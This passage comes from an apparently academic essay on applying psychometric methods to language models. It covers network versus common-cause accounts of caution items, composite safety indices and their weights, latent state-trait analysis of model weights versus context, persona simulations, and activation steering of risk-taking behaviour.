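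Even if the replacement affects only the related items, the earlier answer may still work through a common cause. A model with "strongly disagree" next to Warn in its context may continue as a careless character, which then shapes every later answer. To check this, the researcher can describe a careless character in the system prompt and compare the resulting shifts with those from the replacement. If both changes move the later items in the same proportions, the earlier answer probably works through the character as well. A direct link from Warn to Ask would move Ask by more than those proportions predict.

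### Links between learned associations

*Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) treats the answers as proxies for the variables that influence one another. On this view, liking people and going to parties influence each other in the person, and the two questionnaire answers only reflect those variables. A language model could have something similar, and asking each item in a fresh conversation wouldn't rule it out, because the influence could occur while the model computes a single answer. For example, activations that represent uncertainty about a fact might strengthen activations that represent risk, which make a warning more likely.

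Such a link would be an influence of one learned association on another. *Network psychometrics in educational practice* instead interprets a link between two school test questions as mental processes that the questions share. For a language model, Warn and Ask might both depend on some part of the neural network that responds to possible harm. That part would be a small common cause of both items, not an influence of one on the other. This seems at least as plausible as direct influence in a system that uses the same weights for every question.

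Zhang and Ma point out that a prompt describing a person as 65 years old may also bring in retirement, poor health or a lower income, because these go together in the training text. To study associations more directly, they gave language models and people lists of cue words, including words about the Big Five, and recorded the words each gave in response. Fewer than half of the words appeared in both the human and the model networks. The models' words fell into groups that matched the human groups better than chance, but only partly. These networks show which words go together, but they don't show that changing one disposition in a model would change another.

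Only an intervention can show that, and a simple one may not be enough. Suppose training raises the model's tendency to decline unclear requests by one standard deviation. If the four dispositions formed the complete network above, with links equally strong in both directions, Warn would rise by 0.56, Unsure by 0.42 and Ask by 0.35. If the four items instead had a common cause, and training affected only the answer to Decline, the other three wouldn't move. But examples of declining might also raise caution itself, and then the other three would rise in proportion to their loadings. The network predicts rises in the same proportions, because 0.56, 0.42 and 0.35 are each 0.7 times the item's loading.

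The accounts also differ on what would happen if the researcher raised one disposition while holding another constant. In the network, part of the effect of Decline on Unsure passes through Warn, so holding Warn constant would reduce the rise in Unsure from 0.42 to 0.22. If training had raised a common trait, holding Warn constant would not change the rise in Unsure. To test this, the researcher must first find the activations behind each disposition, because overwriting the model's written answer to Warn would not change the disposition itself.

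### Network analyses of model answers

Few researchers have estimated networks from language models' questionnaire answers. Most work on how models differ, including that of Plisiecki and colleagues, uses components or factors instead. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) estimates a regularized network from language models' answers to survey questions about learning. The network's nodes are five total scores, such as those for self-efficacy and test anxiety, so it can't show whether one item influences another.

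*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) applies the Ising model to language models that act as judges. Each node is a judge, and the links represent dependence between judges' verdicts. The paper proves that a common type of latent-factor model is approximately a special case of such a network, so the two are hard to tell apart for judges, as they are for test items.

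Zhang and Ma's comparison of digital twins with people comes closest to a network study of personality items. The human data it uses as a standard are uncertain, because in one of the two human data sets, items on agreeableness, openness and neuroticism mixed, and the network didn't divide cleanly into the Big Five. A language model whose network lacks the five groups may therefore still resemble some groups of people.

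## Composite indices, in which the answers define the score

A developer can publish a safety score for a language model without deciding whether safety is a hidden trait or a network of habits. Suppose the developer tests whether models tell the truth about their own mistakes, refuse harmful requests, and stay within the permissions a user has given them. Each model gets a score from 0 to 100 for each behaviour, and its safety index is the average of the three. The scores define the index, so this is the simplest form of formative measurement. Researchers also use "formative" for models in which the indicators cause something separate from themselves, and part of the long dispute about formative measurement comes from confusing definition with causation.

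### Causes and components

Edwards and Bagozzi (2000), in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, define a measure as an observed score, such as the number a person circles on a survey, and a construct as a term for some real phenomenon. For one to cause the other, the two must be distinct and vary together, the cause must come first, and rival explanations must be ruled out. Formative examples often fail the first requirement, that the two be distinct. If socioeconomic status means a certain combination of education, income and occupation, then a higher income is part of a higher status, not a cause of it. Edwards and Bagozzi avoid the older label "cause indicators" because some of these relations hold by definition.

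Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, give the two relations separate names. A causal indicator affects a latent variable that exists apart from it, while a composite indicator is one of the numbers in a weighted sum. To illustrate causal indicators they use the answers of 483 people to a national survey of American adults. Three questions asked whether the person had been ill enough to see a doctor in the last year, had been in hospital or disabled in that year, and had been so in the four years before. Such events can change how healthy people feel, and that feeling affects how they rate their health and how satisfied they are with it. The equation is:

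perceived health = intercept + γ₁ × doctor + γ₂ × hospital last year + γ₃ × hospital earlier + other causes

Each γ is an effect, namely the expected change in perceived health if one event had happened and the other two answers had stayed the same. The last term is there because illness is not the only thing that makes people feel unhealthy. The developer's safety index has a different equation:

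index = w₁ × truthfulness + w₂ × refusal + w₃ × permissions

A composite index has no term for other causes, and its weights are the developer's decisions, so they can't be wrong in the way an estimate of an effect can. Age could affect how healthy someone feels, but it isn't part of what "perceived health" means. Bollen and Bauldry call such a variable a covariate and include it only to avoid biased estimates of the other effects.

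The difference can be tested. If the three events really affect perceived health, their estimated effects should be about the same whether the researcher uses self-rated health or satisfaction as the outcome, apart from chance and a change of scale. Composite weights chosen to predict an outcome can change with that outcome. For example, the weights that best predict customer complaints might be largest for truthfulness, while those that best predict security incidents might be largest for permissions.

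A user's trust in a language model would be a more natural case for causal indicators. An invented quotation or an admitted mistake could change how much the user trusts the model, and that trust could then affect whether the user checks its work. Trust is a state of the user, separate from these events. The safety index doesn't reflect any such separate state, and the three scores and their weights fully determine its value.

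### Why agreement among the components is no test

Suppose that, across many models, truthfulness and refusal correlate at 0.8 and neither correlates with permissions. The average correlation is 0.27, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.52, below the usual threshold of 0.7. If the developer drops permissions, alpha rises to 0.89. Dropping it would be sensible in a questionnaire that is supposed to reflect one trait, but in this index it removes the only evidence on whether a model does things the user never allowed.

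Bollen and Bauldry make the same point with social interaction, which a researcher might assess by the time people spend with friends, family, strangers and coworkers. Someone who sees a lot of their coworkers may not see a lot of their family. Leaving out coworkers changes what the total means, and when the indicators are causal and correlated, it can also bias the estimated effects of the others.

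Low agreement among a score's items doesn't show that the score is formative. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, complains that some researchers find low internal consistency and then declare their measures formative, when they may have written bad reflective items. High agreement is also inconclusive, because the parts of an index can happen to correlate. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, objects more generally to inferring the nature of a construct from statistical output. For an organisation's digital capability, a reflective model fits the theory if technological, managerial and learning skills all result from one general capability. If they are separate resources that can't replace one another, a composite model fits. The developer of a safety index likewise has to say what "safety"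 means before alpha can count for or against the index.

### How weights decide a ranking

Model A scores 90 on truthfulness, 60 on refusal and 60 on permissions. Model B scores 70, 75 and 70.

| Weights (truthfulness, refusal, permissions) | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70 | 71.7 | B |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 75 | 71.25 | A |

If refusal and permissions share the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever truthfulness has more than about 38% of the total. More testing can't settle which ranking is right, because both rows use the same scores and differ only in the weight given to truthfulness. A user who runs unattended agents may reasonably choose a different weight from a user who wants help with research.

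An index can also have weights that nobody chose. Sühr and colleagues point out in their position paper that MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A plain average over all questions weights law almost six times as heavily as chemistry, so a gain of one percentage point in law makes up for a loss of nearly six in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues see no prior reason why law should be the better indicator of general intelligence.

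Even deliberately chosen weights may not have the expected influence. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) shows that how much each component contributes to differences in the total also depends on its correlations with the other components. In the example of the three behaviours, suppose truthfulness and refusal correlate at 0.8 and all the scores are measured in standard deviations. With equal weights, the index correlates at 0.84 with truthfulness and with refusal, but only at 0.47 with permissions. A ranking by this index therefore mostly reflects truthfulness and refusal.

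Beauducel and Kock correct for this by multiplying the weights by the inverse of the table of correlations. In the example, the weights become 0.56, 0.56 and 1, and every behaviour then correlates with the index at 0.69. This is a problem for an index published every year, because the correlations depend on which models are in the comparison. A model's index could change when other developers release new models, even if its own behaviour stays the same. A developer who thinks that one more point on refusal is worth exactly as much as one more point on permissions should instead keep the equal weights and accept that permissions will have less influence on the ranking.

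The formative equation has no term for errors in the component scores. Edwards gives the example of income, where the figure a person reports may differ from what the person earned. In a test of language models, one source of error is the limited number of test cases. If each behaviour score is the percentage of 100 cases that a model handled well, B's lead of 1.7 points under equal weights has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Distinguishing a lead of that size from chance would take about 2,000 cases per behaviour.

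### Principal components

A principal component is also an index, with weights calculated from the data. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (2006), Borsboom criticises personality psychologists for treating components as causes. They had applied principal component analysis to many personality subtests, often found five components, and described them as "biologically based psychological tendencies". But a component is calculated from the subtest scores, so it can't cause them. Psychologists who think the five traits cause the scores must at least fit a reflective model. When McCrae and colleagues did so in 1996, the five-factor model fitted poorly, even though the tests had been designed around the five components. They attributed the poor fit to problems with factor analysis.

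A large first component is not evidence of a single common cause, either. In the ring of four caution items, where each item influences only its neighbours, the first component explains 49% of the variance, although no single common cause could produce those correlations. The component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across questionnaires given to 50 models describes how the models' scores vary together, but it can't have caused any model's answers. Something in how developers trained the models may have caused those answers, but identifying it would take other evidence.

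### Whether an index measures anything

*Reconsidering Formative Measurement* (Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, 2007) advises researchers to choose reflective measures wherever they can. Edwards treated formative measurement as potentially viable in his paper with Bagozzi, but later concluded that researchers should abandon it.

One of his objections is that a combined score is ambiguous. Survey designers avoid questions that ask for one rating of several things at once, such as an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness. Averaging separate ratings of each brings the ambiguity back. An index of 70 could belong to model A, which scored 90, 60 and 60, or to a model that scored 70 on everything.

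Another objection applies to formative models that include a latent variable and a term for its other causes. The indicators alone can't determine their effects on the latent variable, however many there are, because nobody observes it. The researcher has to add at least two reflective measures that the latent variable influences directly or indirectly. The estimated effects and the meaning of the latent variable then depend partly on which measures the researcher added, which psychometricians call interpretational confounding. If "safety" is whatever combination of the three behaviours best predicts complaints, its meaning changes when the researcher uses security incidents instead.

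Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that effects that change with the outcome are a sign that the researcher has specified the wrong model. Bollen and Bauldry later attributed the disagreement to their distinction between composites and causal indicators. The critics describe composites, whose weights normally shift with the outcome, whereas the effects of causal indicators should stay the same. I find this explanation mostly convincing, but it helps only researchers who have a real latent variable with measurable effects.

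The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Edwards recommends treating facets such as satisfaction with pay and with coworkers as causes of overall job satisfaction, which is itself measured with general statements such as "In general, I am satisfied with my job". This is nearly Bollen and Bauldry's model of perceived health, except that Edwards also allows for error in measuring each facet. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011), a group that includes both Howell and Borsboom, list the formative relation among the legitimate alternatives to the reflective one. Even so, according to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors now reject formative measurement. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) titled their reply *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report*.

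*Constructed measures and causal inference* criticises both models because there are usually several things with causal power behind a score, not one. That seems true of the safety index. If so, on the causal theory of validity, the index has the same standing as a total score in a network model. It can summarise three valid measurements without itself being a valid measurement.

### What an index can support

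For a summary or a ranking, the developer needs only to publish the weights and the component scores, so that users who disagree with the weights can apply their own. When a construct is only a combination of its parts, Edwards similarly advises dropping it from the analysis and studying the parts jointly.

A developer can also require a minimum index score for release, provided it accepts that strength in one behaviour will make up for weakness in another. With equal weights and a threshold of 70, model A just passes, although it fails 40% of the tests on harmful requests. If the developer also requires at least 65 on each behaviour, A fails and B passes. To choose between these rules, the developer must decide which failures are tolerable, but it does not need a theory of what causes them.

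Researchers can check with data whether the single number leaves out something users need. *Specifying Composites in Structural Equation Modeling* (Henseler, Yu and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to test whether a composite fully transmits the effects of its components. If security incidents depended on the three behaviours only through the index, models with the same index would have the same expected number of incidents, whatever their mix of scores. If models with low permissions scores had more incidents than others with the same index, users would need the permissions score as well. Researchers can't run this test if they analyse only the average.

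Like any trait that only summarises behaviour, an index can't explain that behaviour. A published index can still have effects, for instance when customers choose the top-ranked model or a developer trains the next model to score higher.

The index also gives no reason to expect good behaviour outside its components. For example, a researcher would have to test separately whether model B flatters its users.

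## Separating the model's weights from the conversation as sources of variation

The safety index gives model B one number, but model B might refuse fewer harmful requests if its system prompt told it to play a villain. Any score for a language model depends on both the weights and the context, so researchers have to separate the two before they can say the score describes the model. Psychologists have a similar problem, because people answer differently on a bad day. Latent state-trait theory is one well-known way to handle it. Steyer, Schmitt and Eid described the theory in *Latent state-trait theory and research in personality and individual differences* (1999), and Steyer, Mayer, Geiser and Cole revised it in 2015.

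### Trait, situation and error

The theory divides an observed answer into three parts:

answer = trait + situational deviation + error

Suppose a researcher gives the Warn item to model A many times in two contexts. Its answers average 4.5 after a conversation about medicines and 3.5 after one about tidying files. Each average is a state, the respondent's expected answer in that situation. The trait is the respondent's expected answer across situations, which is 4.0 if the two contexts are equally common. The situational deviation is the state minus the trait, so it is +0.5 for medicines and −0.5 for files. If model A answers 5 on one occasion after the conversation about medicines, that answer is the sum of the trait, the situational deviation and an error of 0.5 (5 = 4.0 + 0.5 + 0.5).

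The state is E(Y | person, situation) and the trait is E(Y | person). *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* explains that "person" here means the person at the time of measurement, so the same individual can have a different trait value in ten years.

Across many respondents, each of the three parts has a variance. Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, give the standard coefficients, which are shares of the total variance:

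- Consistency is the share that comes from the trait.
- Occasion specificity is the share that comes from the situational deviation.
- Reliability is the sum of the two, so it is everything except error.

A good test can have low consistency. Nacke and Mayer point out that a questionnaire about anxiety as a lasting trait should have high consistency, while one about how anxious people feel right now should have high occasion specificity.

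### Weights in the place of the person

The theory carries over to language models fairly naturally:

| In the theory | For people | For language models |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The individual at that time | The weights |
| Situation | Mood, place, company | The system prompt and earlier turns |
| Error | Slips and guesses | Random sampling of tokens |
| Change of person | Ageing, therapy | Further training |

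*Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes* gives three reasons why a person's answers vary over time: the trait has changed, the situation is different, or there is random error. These are hard to tell apart in people. With a language model, a researcher can keep the same weights, copy the context exactly and repeat the question, so any remaining variation is error. This requires access to a fixed version of the model. If a commercial chatbot scores 4.0 in March and 3.5 in June, the company may have replaced the weights or edited a system prompt that users can't see.

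Researchers can also give every model the same contexts, whereas people partly choose their own situations. A cautious person may avoid dangerous places, which makes it hard to tell how much of their behaviour comes from the person and how much from the place. When all models answer in the same contexts, lasting differences between their averages must come from the weights or the software that runs them.

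At temperature zero a model gives practically the same answer to the same prompt every time, so there is almost no measurement error and reliability is close to 1. Its answers may still change completely with the context, so high reliability doesn't show that the model has a stable trait.

### How many contexts an average needs

Suppose a researcher gives the Warn item to a large number of models, each in its own randomly chosen context. The trait accounts for 0.30 of the variance, the situation for 0.50 and error for 0.20. Reliability is high, at 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, but consistency is only 0.30 because most of the reliable variance comes from the contexts.

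Averaging over ten independent contexts leaves the trait variance at 0.30 and divides the rest by ten, so the trait's share is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07) = 0.81. Repeating the question in a single context helps much less, because it reduces only the error:

| Procedure | Trait's share of the variance |
|---|---|
| One answer in one context | 0.30 |
| Average of 20 answers in one context | 0.37 |
| Average over 10 contexts, one answer in each | 0.81 |
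| Average over 21 contexts, one answer in each | 0.90 |

Many studies of language models repeat each item many times under one prompt. This gives a precise estimate of the model's state under that prompt, and that precision is easy to mistake for evidence of a trait.

The researcher needs fewer contexts if every model gets the same ones. Suppose model B's answers to Warn average 4.0 after the conversation about medicines and 2.0 after the one about files, a drop of 2 points, while A's answers fall by 1 point. The average drop of 1.5 points is the shared effect of the context, and it cancels out of the comparison if both models answer in both contexts. The difference between their drops is an interaction between model and context, and it can affect the comparison, since A leads by 0.5 points after medicines and by 1.5 after files.

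Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, explain that a study can separate these two effects only if it uses fixed situations, which the researcher defines in advance and keeps the same for everyone. When the situations are unknown, the deviation combines both effects. If 0.35 of the 0.50 in the example were a shared effect and 0.15 an interaction, averaging over the same ten contexts for every model would give a trait share of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.015 + 0.02), or 0.90.

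Tinhof and Mayer describe statistical models that also allow a separate trait level for each fixed situation. They use the example of 425 people who filled in a Big Five questionnaire about themselves in everyday life and again about themselves on the internet. A researcher could estimate a language model's caution separately for ordinary conversation and for work on a user's files. If the two estimates correlated only weakly across models, a single caution score would mislead anyone choosing a model for either purpose.

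### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Psychologists can sample the situations people meet in daily life by sending them short questionnaires during the day. A language model has no daily life to sample, so the researcher decides which contexts count and how often each one occurs. Consistency depends heavily on this choice. Suppose the trait variance is 0.30 and the error variance is 0.20. A researcher who only rephrases the instructions might get a situational variance of 0.05 and a consistency of 0.55. Another who includes system prompts asking the model to play villains and saints might get 2.0 and 0.12 for the same models. A statement about how much of a model's behaviour comes from its weights therefore needs a description of the contexts, which should ideally resemble real use.

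It is also unclear whether the weights are the right counterpart of the person. The same weights can answer as a cheerful nurse or as a bitter gambler, and a persona that keeps its character through many different conversations may resemble a person more than the weights do. Differences between personas count as situational variance if the weights are treated as the person, because personas are part of the context, but as trait variance if the persona is. A researcher who reports a consistency has to say whether it refers to the weights or to the persona.

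The trait in this theory is also only an average. *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models* notes that the trait is by definition uncorrelated with the situational deviations and the errors. Any respondent whose answers have an expected value therefore has such a trait, even a model whose warnings about medicines and about files come from two unrelated habits. The causal theory of validity requires the trait to cause the answers, and an average of the answers doesn't cause them. High consistency in shared contexts shows that something in the weights makes some models give higher answers than others, but that something may be several things.

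With several items, a researcher can look for a common cause separately among models and among contexts. Nacke and Mayer use an equation with two loadings for each item:

answer = intercept + trait loading × trait + state loading × situational deviation + error

The trait loadings describe how the four caution items vary together across models, and the state loadings describe how they vary together across contexts within a model. The two sets of loadings can differ, since a pattern across models is weak evidence of the pattern within any one model. If Warn and Ask had high trait loadings but only Warn had a high state loading, a context that raised Warn would leave Ask almost unchanged.

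An average also doesn't show how much a respondent varies. The psychologist William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a person's whole distribution of states. On this view, an extravert acts extraverted more often than other people do, but still has quiet moments. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), Fleeson found that Big Five behaviour often varies more within people than between them, with differences between people typically making up 20% to 40% of the variance.

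Fleeson's view suits language models well. Suppose one model's expected answers to Ask lie between 3 and 4 in every context and average 3.5. Another model's expected answers are 5 in five of eight contexts and 1 in the other three, so they also average 3.5. Both models have the same trait value, but a developer who worries about deleted files should prefer the first, or at least find out what the three contexts where the second scores 1 have in common.

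### What Reddit posts show about people

Harry and colleagues measured how much of people's psychology, as it appears in their writing, depends on context. They collected 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, three per person, each from a different forum. Two text-analysis methods extracted features from every post, and GPT-4o then answered questionnaires as if it were the post's author. This produced scores on 26 dimensions, including the Big Five. Between 26% and 28% of the variance was between people, and Harry and colleagues attribute the rest to context. The study used GPT-4o to help measure human writers, so the result doesn't show how stable GPT-4o itself is.

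The result needs correcting even as a finding about people. The 72% to 74% includes error, because one post per forum is too few to separate error from context. The between-person share is too high, because an average of three posts still contains a third of the variance between a person's posts. If a researcher treats the variance of these averages as variance between people, a group with no lasting differences will seem to have a between-person share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%. This may be why the shares for all 26 dimensions fell between 25% and 31%.

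Harry and colleagues acknowledge that 26% is likely an upper bound. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) corrected for the small number of posts and found a between-person share of about 1% for the Big Five. But scores for the same dimension from the two text-analysis methods correlated at only 0.06 on average. Scores this noisy would hide most lasting differences between people, so the 1% figure doesn't show that people have almost no personality.

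### Personas given to models

In a separate experiment, Harry and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 127 questions, such as whether it is acceptable to lie to protect someone's feelings. Each model answered every question once without a profile and once under each of six psychological profiles, such as an anxious person who seeks reassurance. The answers changed when the prompt contained a profile but depended little on which profile it was, so Harry and colleagues call the models "state-blind".

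The label is misleading because the experiment tested role-play. The prompt told the model that it was the person in the profile and should answer as that person, yet Harry and colleagues discuss the result as a failure to notice the user's state of mind. Their measure was also crude. They used another neural network to compare the meanings of answers, and two answers to the same question can be similar because they share a topic, even if one recommends lying and the other doesn't. The three models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about how current models respond to a described state.

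Harry and Feng propose that identity is a state that the situation brings out, and that a fixed persona leaves this out. The same person may be formal in a meeting and joke with friends at dinner. They had one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, simulate the 1,667 Reddit users in the forums where they had posted, with three kinds of prompt, and averaged the results over the Big Five:

| Source of the scores | Share of variance between people |
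|---|---|
| Model, with a fixed description of the person | 0.91 |
| Model, with the same description and the name of the forum | 0.80 |
| Model, with an identity chosen to suit the forum | 0.29 |
| Real posts | 0.01 |

In latent state-trait terms, the personas are the persons here, and the weights never change. The first prompt apparently left out the forum. If so, the model received the same text for all three of a user's forums, and its ratings could differ only by chance. The share of 0.91 would then show that there was little sampling noise, but not whether a persona stays stable across situations. The second prompt, which added the forum's name, is more informative. It lowered the share by only 0.11, so the description of the person mattered far more than the forum, though a name alone is a weak way to represent a situation.

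The third prompt came closer to the real posts on average, but the results varied by trait. The share was 0.02 for extraversion and between 0.49 and 0.59 for three other traits. For neuroticism the estimate was −0.25, although a true share can't be negative. The real posts are also a doubtful standard, because their scores come from noisy text analysis, while the model rated itself directly in character. Some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.01 is probably due to this difference in measurement error.

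Harry and Feng also prove that a simulation with fixed personas can't reproduce how a particular person differs from what is typical of their kind. The simulation's answers depend only on the persona, the context and chance, so if neither the persona nor the context contains information about those differences, the answers can't correlate with them. This result limits the simulation of people but leaves open whether a language model has traits of its own. It also wouldn't hold for a persona written from records of the person's behaviour in many situations.

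In their other experiment, Harry and Feng used a model to simulate a survey of Black adults in the United States about advertisements for clinical trials. The survey had found that the appeal of an advertisement about blood pressure depended on the reader's trust in the healthcare system. With a fixed persona, the model reproduced the direction of five of the six published effects. When Harry and Feng added one sentence naming the advertisement's theme, it reproduced none of them. A persona's answers to one version of a prompt are therefore poor evidence of how it would answer in general.

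None of these results show how much variation comes from the weights and how much from the context. A researcher could measure this by crossing the two, for example by giving 20 models the same 10 personas in the same 10 situations, with 5 repetitions of each combination. This would produce 10,000 answers per item. The spread among the repetitions gives the error, and averages over the other factors give separate variances for models, personas and situations. The remaining variance shows how much the effect of a persona depends on the model that plays it. Harry and colleagues crossed three models with seven prompts, but they compared the similarity of whole answers and did not calculate trait scores.

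### Repeated tests and long conversations

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, repeatedly gave personality questionnaires to people and to language models. The models' scores varied significantly more from one test to the next than people's did, and were highly sensitive to changes in the wording of the items. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's personality is "distributed", meaning that it depends on the input and lacks the stability of a human personality.

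When the same prompt gives a model different scores on different days, the cause is usually random sampling, which the researcher can average out. A model can have a stable expected answer and still give scattered answers at a high temperature. Sensitivity to wording is situational variance, and averaging over repetitions of one wording does not reduce it. Only situational variance supports the claim that a model's personality depends on the input.

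Personas can also fade during a conversation, which researchers call persona drift. According to Harry and Feng, a 2026 study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that observers saw less of the assigned persona as long conversations went on. In latent state-trait terms, this is a change of state, and a new conversation with the same system prompt would start with the original persona.

Drift also means that several answers from one conversation are not independent measurements. They share much of their context, so their situational deviations are likely to be similar. Suppose the deviations at any two points in the conversation correlate at 0.6. With the shares from the earlier example, averaging ten answers from the conversation reduces the situational variance from 0.50 to 0.32, and the trait share of the average is 0.47. Averaging ten answers from independent contexts reduces the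 situational variance to 0.05 and gives a trait share of 0.81.

Researchers can measure drift more cleanly in language models than psychologists can measure a change of mood in people. They can save a conversation after 1, 20 and 50 turns and ask the four caution items in separate copies of it, while the original continues without the questions. Comparing the answers with those from neutral conversations of the same length would show whether the subject matter or just the length causes the change. They should repeat this with many conversations, because one may drift towards caution and another away from it.

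## Changing a model's internal activations and watching the answers

The personas in the last section were all described in the prompt. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a direction to the model's activations while it processes an ordinary question. This is closer to intervening on the trait itself, provided the direction represents the trait and not some other property of the texts used to derive it.

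### How researchers find a direction and add it

The stages in which a language model computes its activations are called layers, and a model of moderate size has about 30 of them. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, describe a typical procedure. Here it is with lists of three numbers instead of the usual several thousand:

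1. Write pairs of contrasting texts. One text might tell the model to act as someone who bets large sums on a hand of cards, and the other to act as someone who never gambles.
2. Run the texts through the model and record the activations at each layer.
3. Average the activations for each kind of text and subtract. If the risky texts average (3, 1, 2) and the cautious ones (0, 1, −2), the difference is (3, 0, 4).
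4. Divide the difference by its length, which is 5. This gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8).
5. Measure how much the model's activations ordinarily vary along the direction. If their standard deviation is 0.5, a dose of 1 is 0.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), or (0.3, 0, 0.4).
6. Add the dose at every token in several middle layers while the model answers a question. Then ask again with the dose subtracted. The difference between the two results is the swing.

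Averaging in step 3 tends to remove features that vary from text to text within both groups, but the direction keeps any feature that consistently separates the groups, whether or not it is the trait. Step 5 is needed because the raw differences vary in length more than a hundredfold between layers, so a fixed amount could overwhelm one model and hardly affect another.

The researcher still has to choose the layers and the dose. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) added a tiny amount of a Big Five direction at each layer in turn and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They combined the layer that responded most on neutral prompts with one picked separately for each prompt. They used the largest dose that kept the text's average fluency rating at 3.5 or above on a 1-to-5 scale. These are sensible ways to get a strong effect without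 gibberish. But a layer where any disturbance has a large effect would also score well, so the choice of layer is no evidence about where the trait is.

### Random directions as a control

Adding almost anything to the activations changes the answers a little. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore drew eight random directions for each model and added them to the same layers at the same doses as the risk directions. At a dose of 8, random directions moved questionnaire scores five to nine times as far as at a dose of 1. A researcher who compared a heavily steered model only with the unaltered one could easily mistake a shift that random directions also cause for an effect of the trait.

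Kocielnik and colleagues divide every swing by the standard deviation of the swings from random directions in the same model and on the same test. Suppose the swings from random directions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a risk direction produces a swing of 0.7. The risk direction then has an effect of 7 control units. They count an effect only if it exceeds 3.5 units in the intended direction, a high threshold they use because eight random directions give only a rough estimate of the scatter.

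The units also make models easier to compare. On one task, the swings from all the steering methods varied ten times as much in the most responsive model as in the least responsive one. The division reduced this ratio to about 2. The correction failed for one of the two questionnaires, where the models that random directions moved most were not the ones that the risk directions moved most. Pooled results on that questionnaire are therefore less trustworthy.

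### Risk-taking in four small models

Kocielnik and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3. They used two gambling tasks from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards and decides in advance how many cards to turn. Each good card earns points, but a loss card ends the round with a penalty. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the model decides in advance how many times to pump a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point. For both tasks, the researchers compared the probability the model gave to numbers above half the maximum with the probability it gave to the rest.

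They used two self-report questionnaires. The first was a 44-item Big Five questionnaire that never mentions risk, and they combined its five traits into a profile typical of human risk-takers. The second was DOSPERT, which has 30 items about how likely the respondent is to do various risky things. They gave each item in a fresh context and read the answers from token probabilities.

The nine methods for finding a direction differ mainly in where the contrast comes from:

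- Two methods use instructions for the task, such as telling the model to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible, or to be extremely cautious.
- Two use the model's own choices and no written contrast at all. The researchers showed the model dozens of card boards, ranked them by how many cards it tended to turn, and contrasted the activations for the upper and lower halves.
- Three use descriptions of a risk-taking person, such as a thrill-seeker, and never mention the tasks.
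- Two use Big Five profiles, in which the risk-taker is outgoing, imaginative, careless, disagreeable and calm. No phrase mentions risk.

For directions that depend on a task, the researchers built a version for each task and tested behaviour on the matching one. They repeated every measurement under 20 conditions that varied the wording of the contrast, the layers and an irrelevant role in the system prompt, such as a makeup artist. The median swings at a dose of 1, in control units, were:

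| Source of the direction | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Each cell is one method applied to one model on one test. Directions from the two kinds of personal description exceeded the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report cells and in none of the 40 behavioural cells. Directions from the model's own choices exceeded the threshold in all 16 behavioural cells but barely moved self-report. Only the task instructions moved both, in 11 of 16 behavioural cells and 24 of 32 self-report cells.

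Raising the dose didn't help, as the average behavioural effect of the personal descriptions stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 units at doses from 0.5 to 8. At doses of 2 and above, some of these supposedly risk-seeking directions even made Qwen more cautious with cards. Weak steering doesn't explain this either, because putting the same descriptions in the system prompt moved the models' answers much further, by a median factor of 11 over all the texts, but mostly on the questionnaires. About 15% of the descriptions' total effect was on behaviour, compared with 51% for the task instructions.

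Changing a causal trait should change both what the model reports and what it does. The directions from personal descriptions fail this test. The directions from the model's own choices also fail, partly because they don't change its self-reports. They also transfer poorly between tasks. Someone with a general taste for risk should turn more cards in one task and pump more in the other, but a direction from one task kept only 7% of its effect on the other.

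These directions may have little to do with a taste for risk. A model presumably turns more cards on boards with good odds, so the contrast between the two halves includes a difference between good and bad boards. Adding the direction might make the model treat any board as favourable. That would explain why adding it raised the number of cards turned in every model but had no effect on the balloon task.

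The balloon results require extra caution. The models rarely answered that task with a bare number, so the permitted answers together received only about 4% of the probability, and the researchers calculated the scores from that share. On the card task, the share was 98%.

### What the wording contributed

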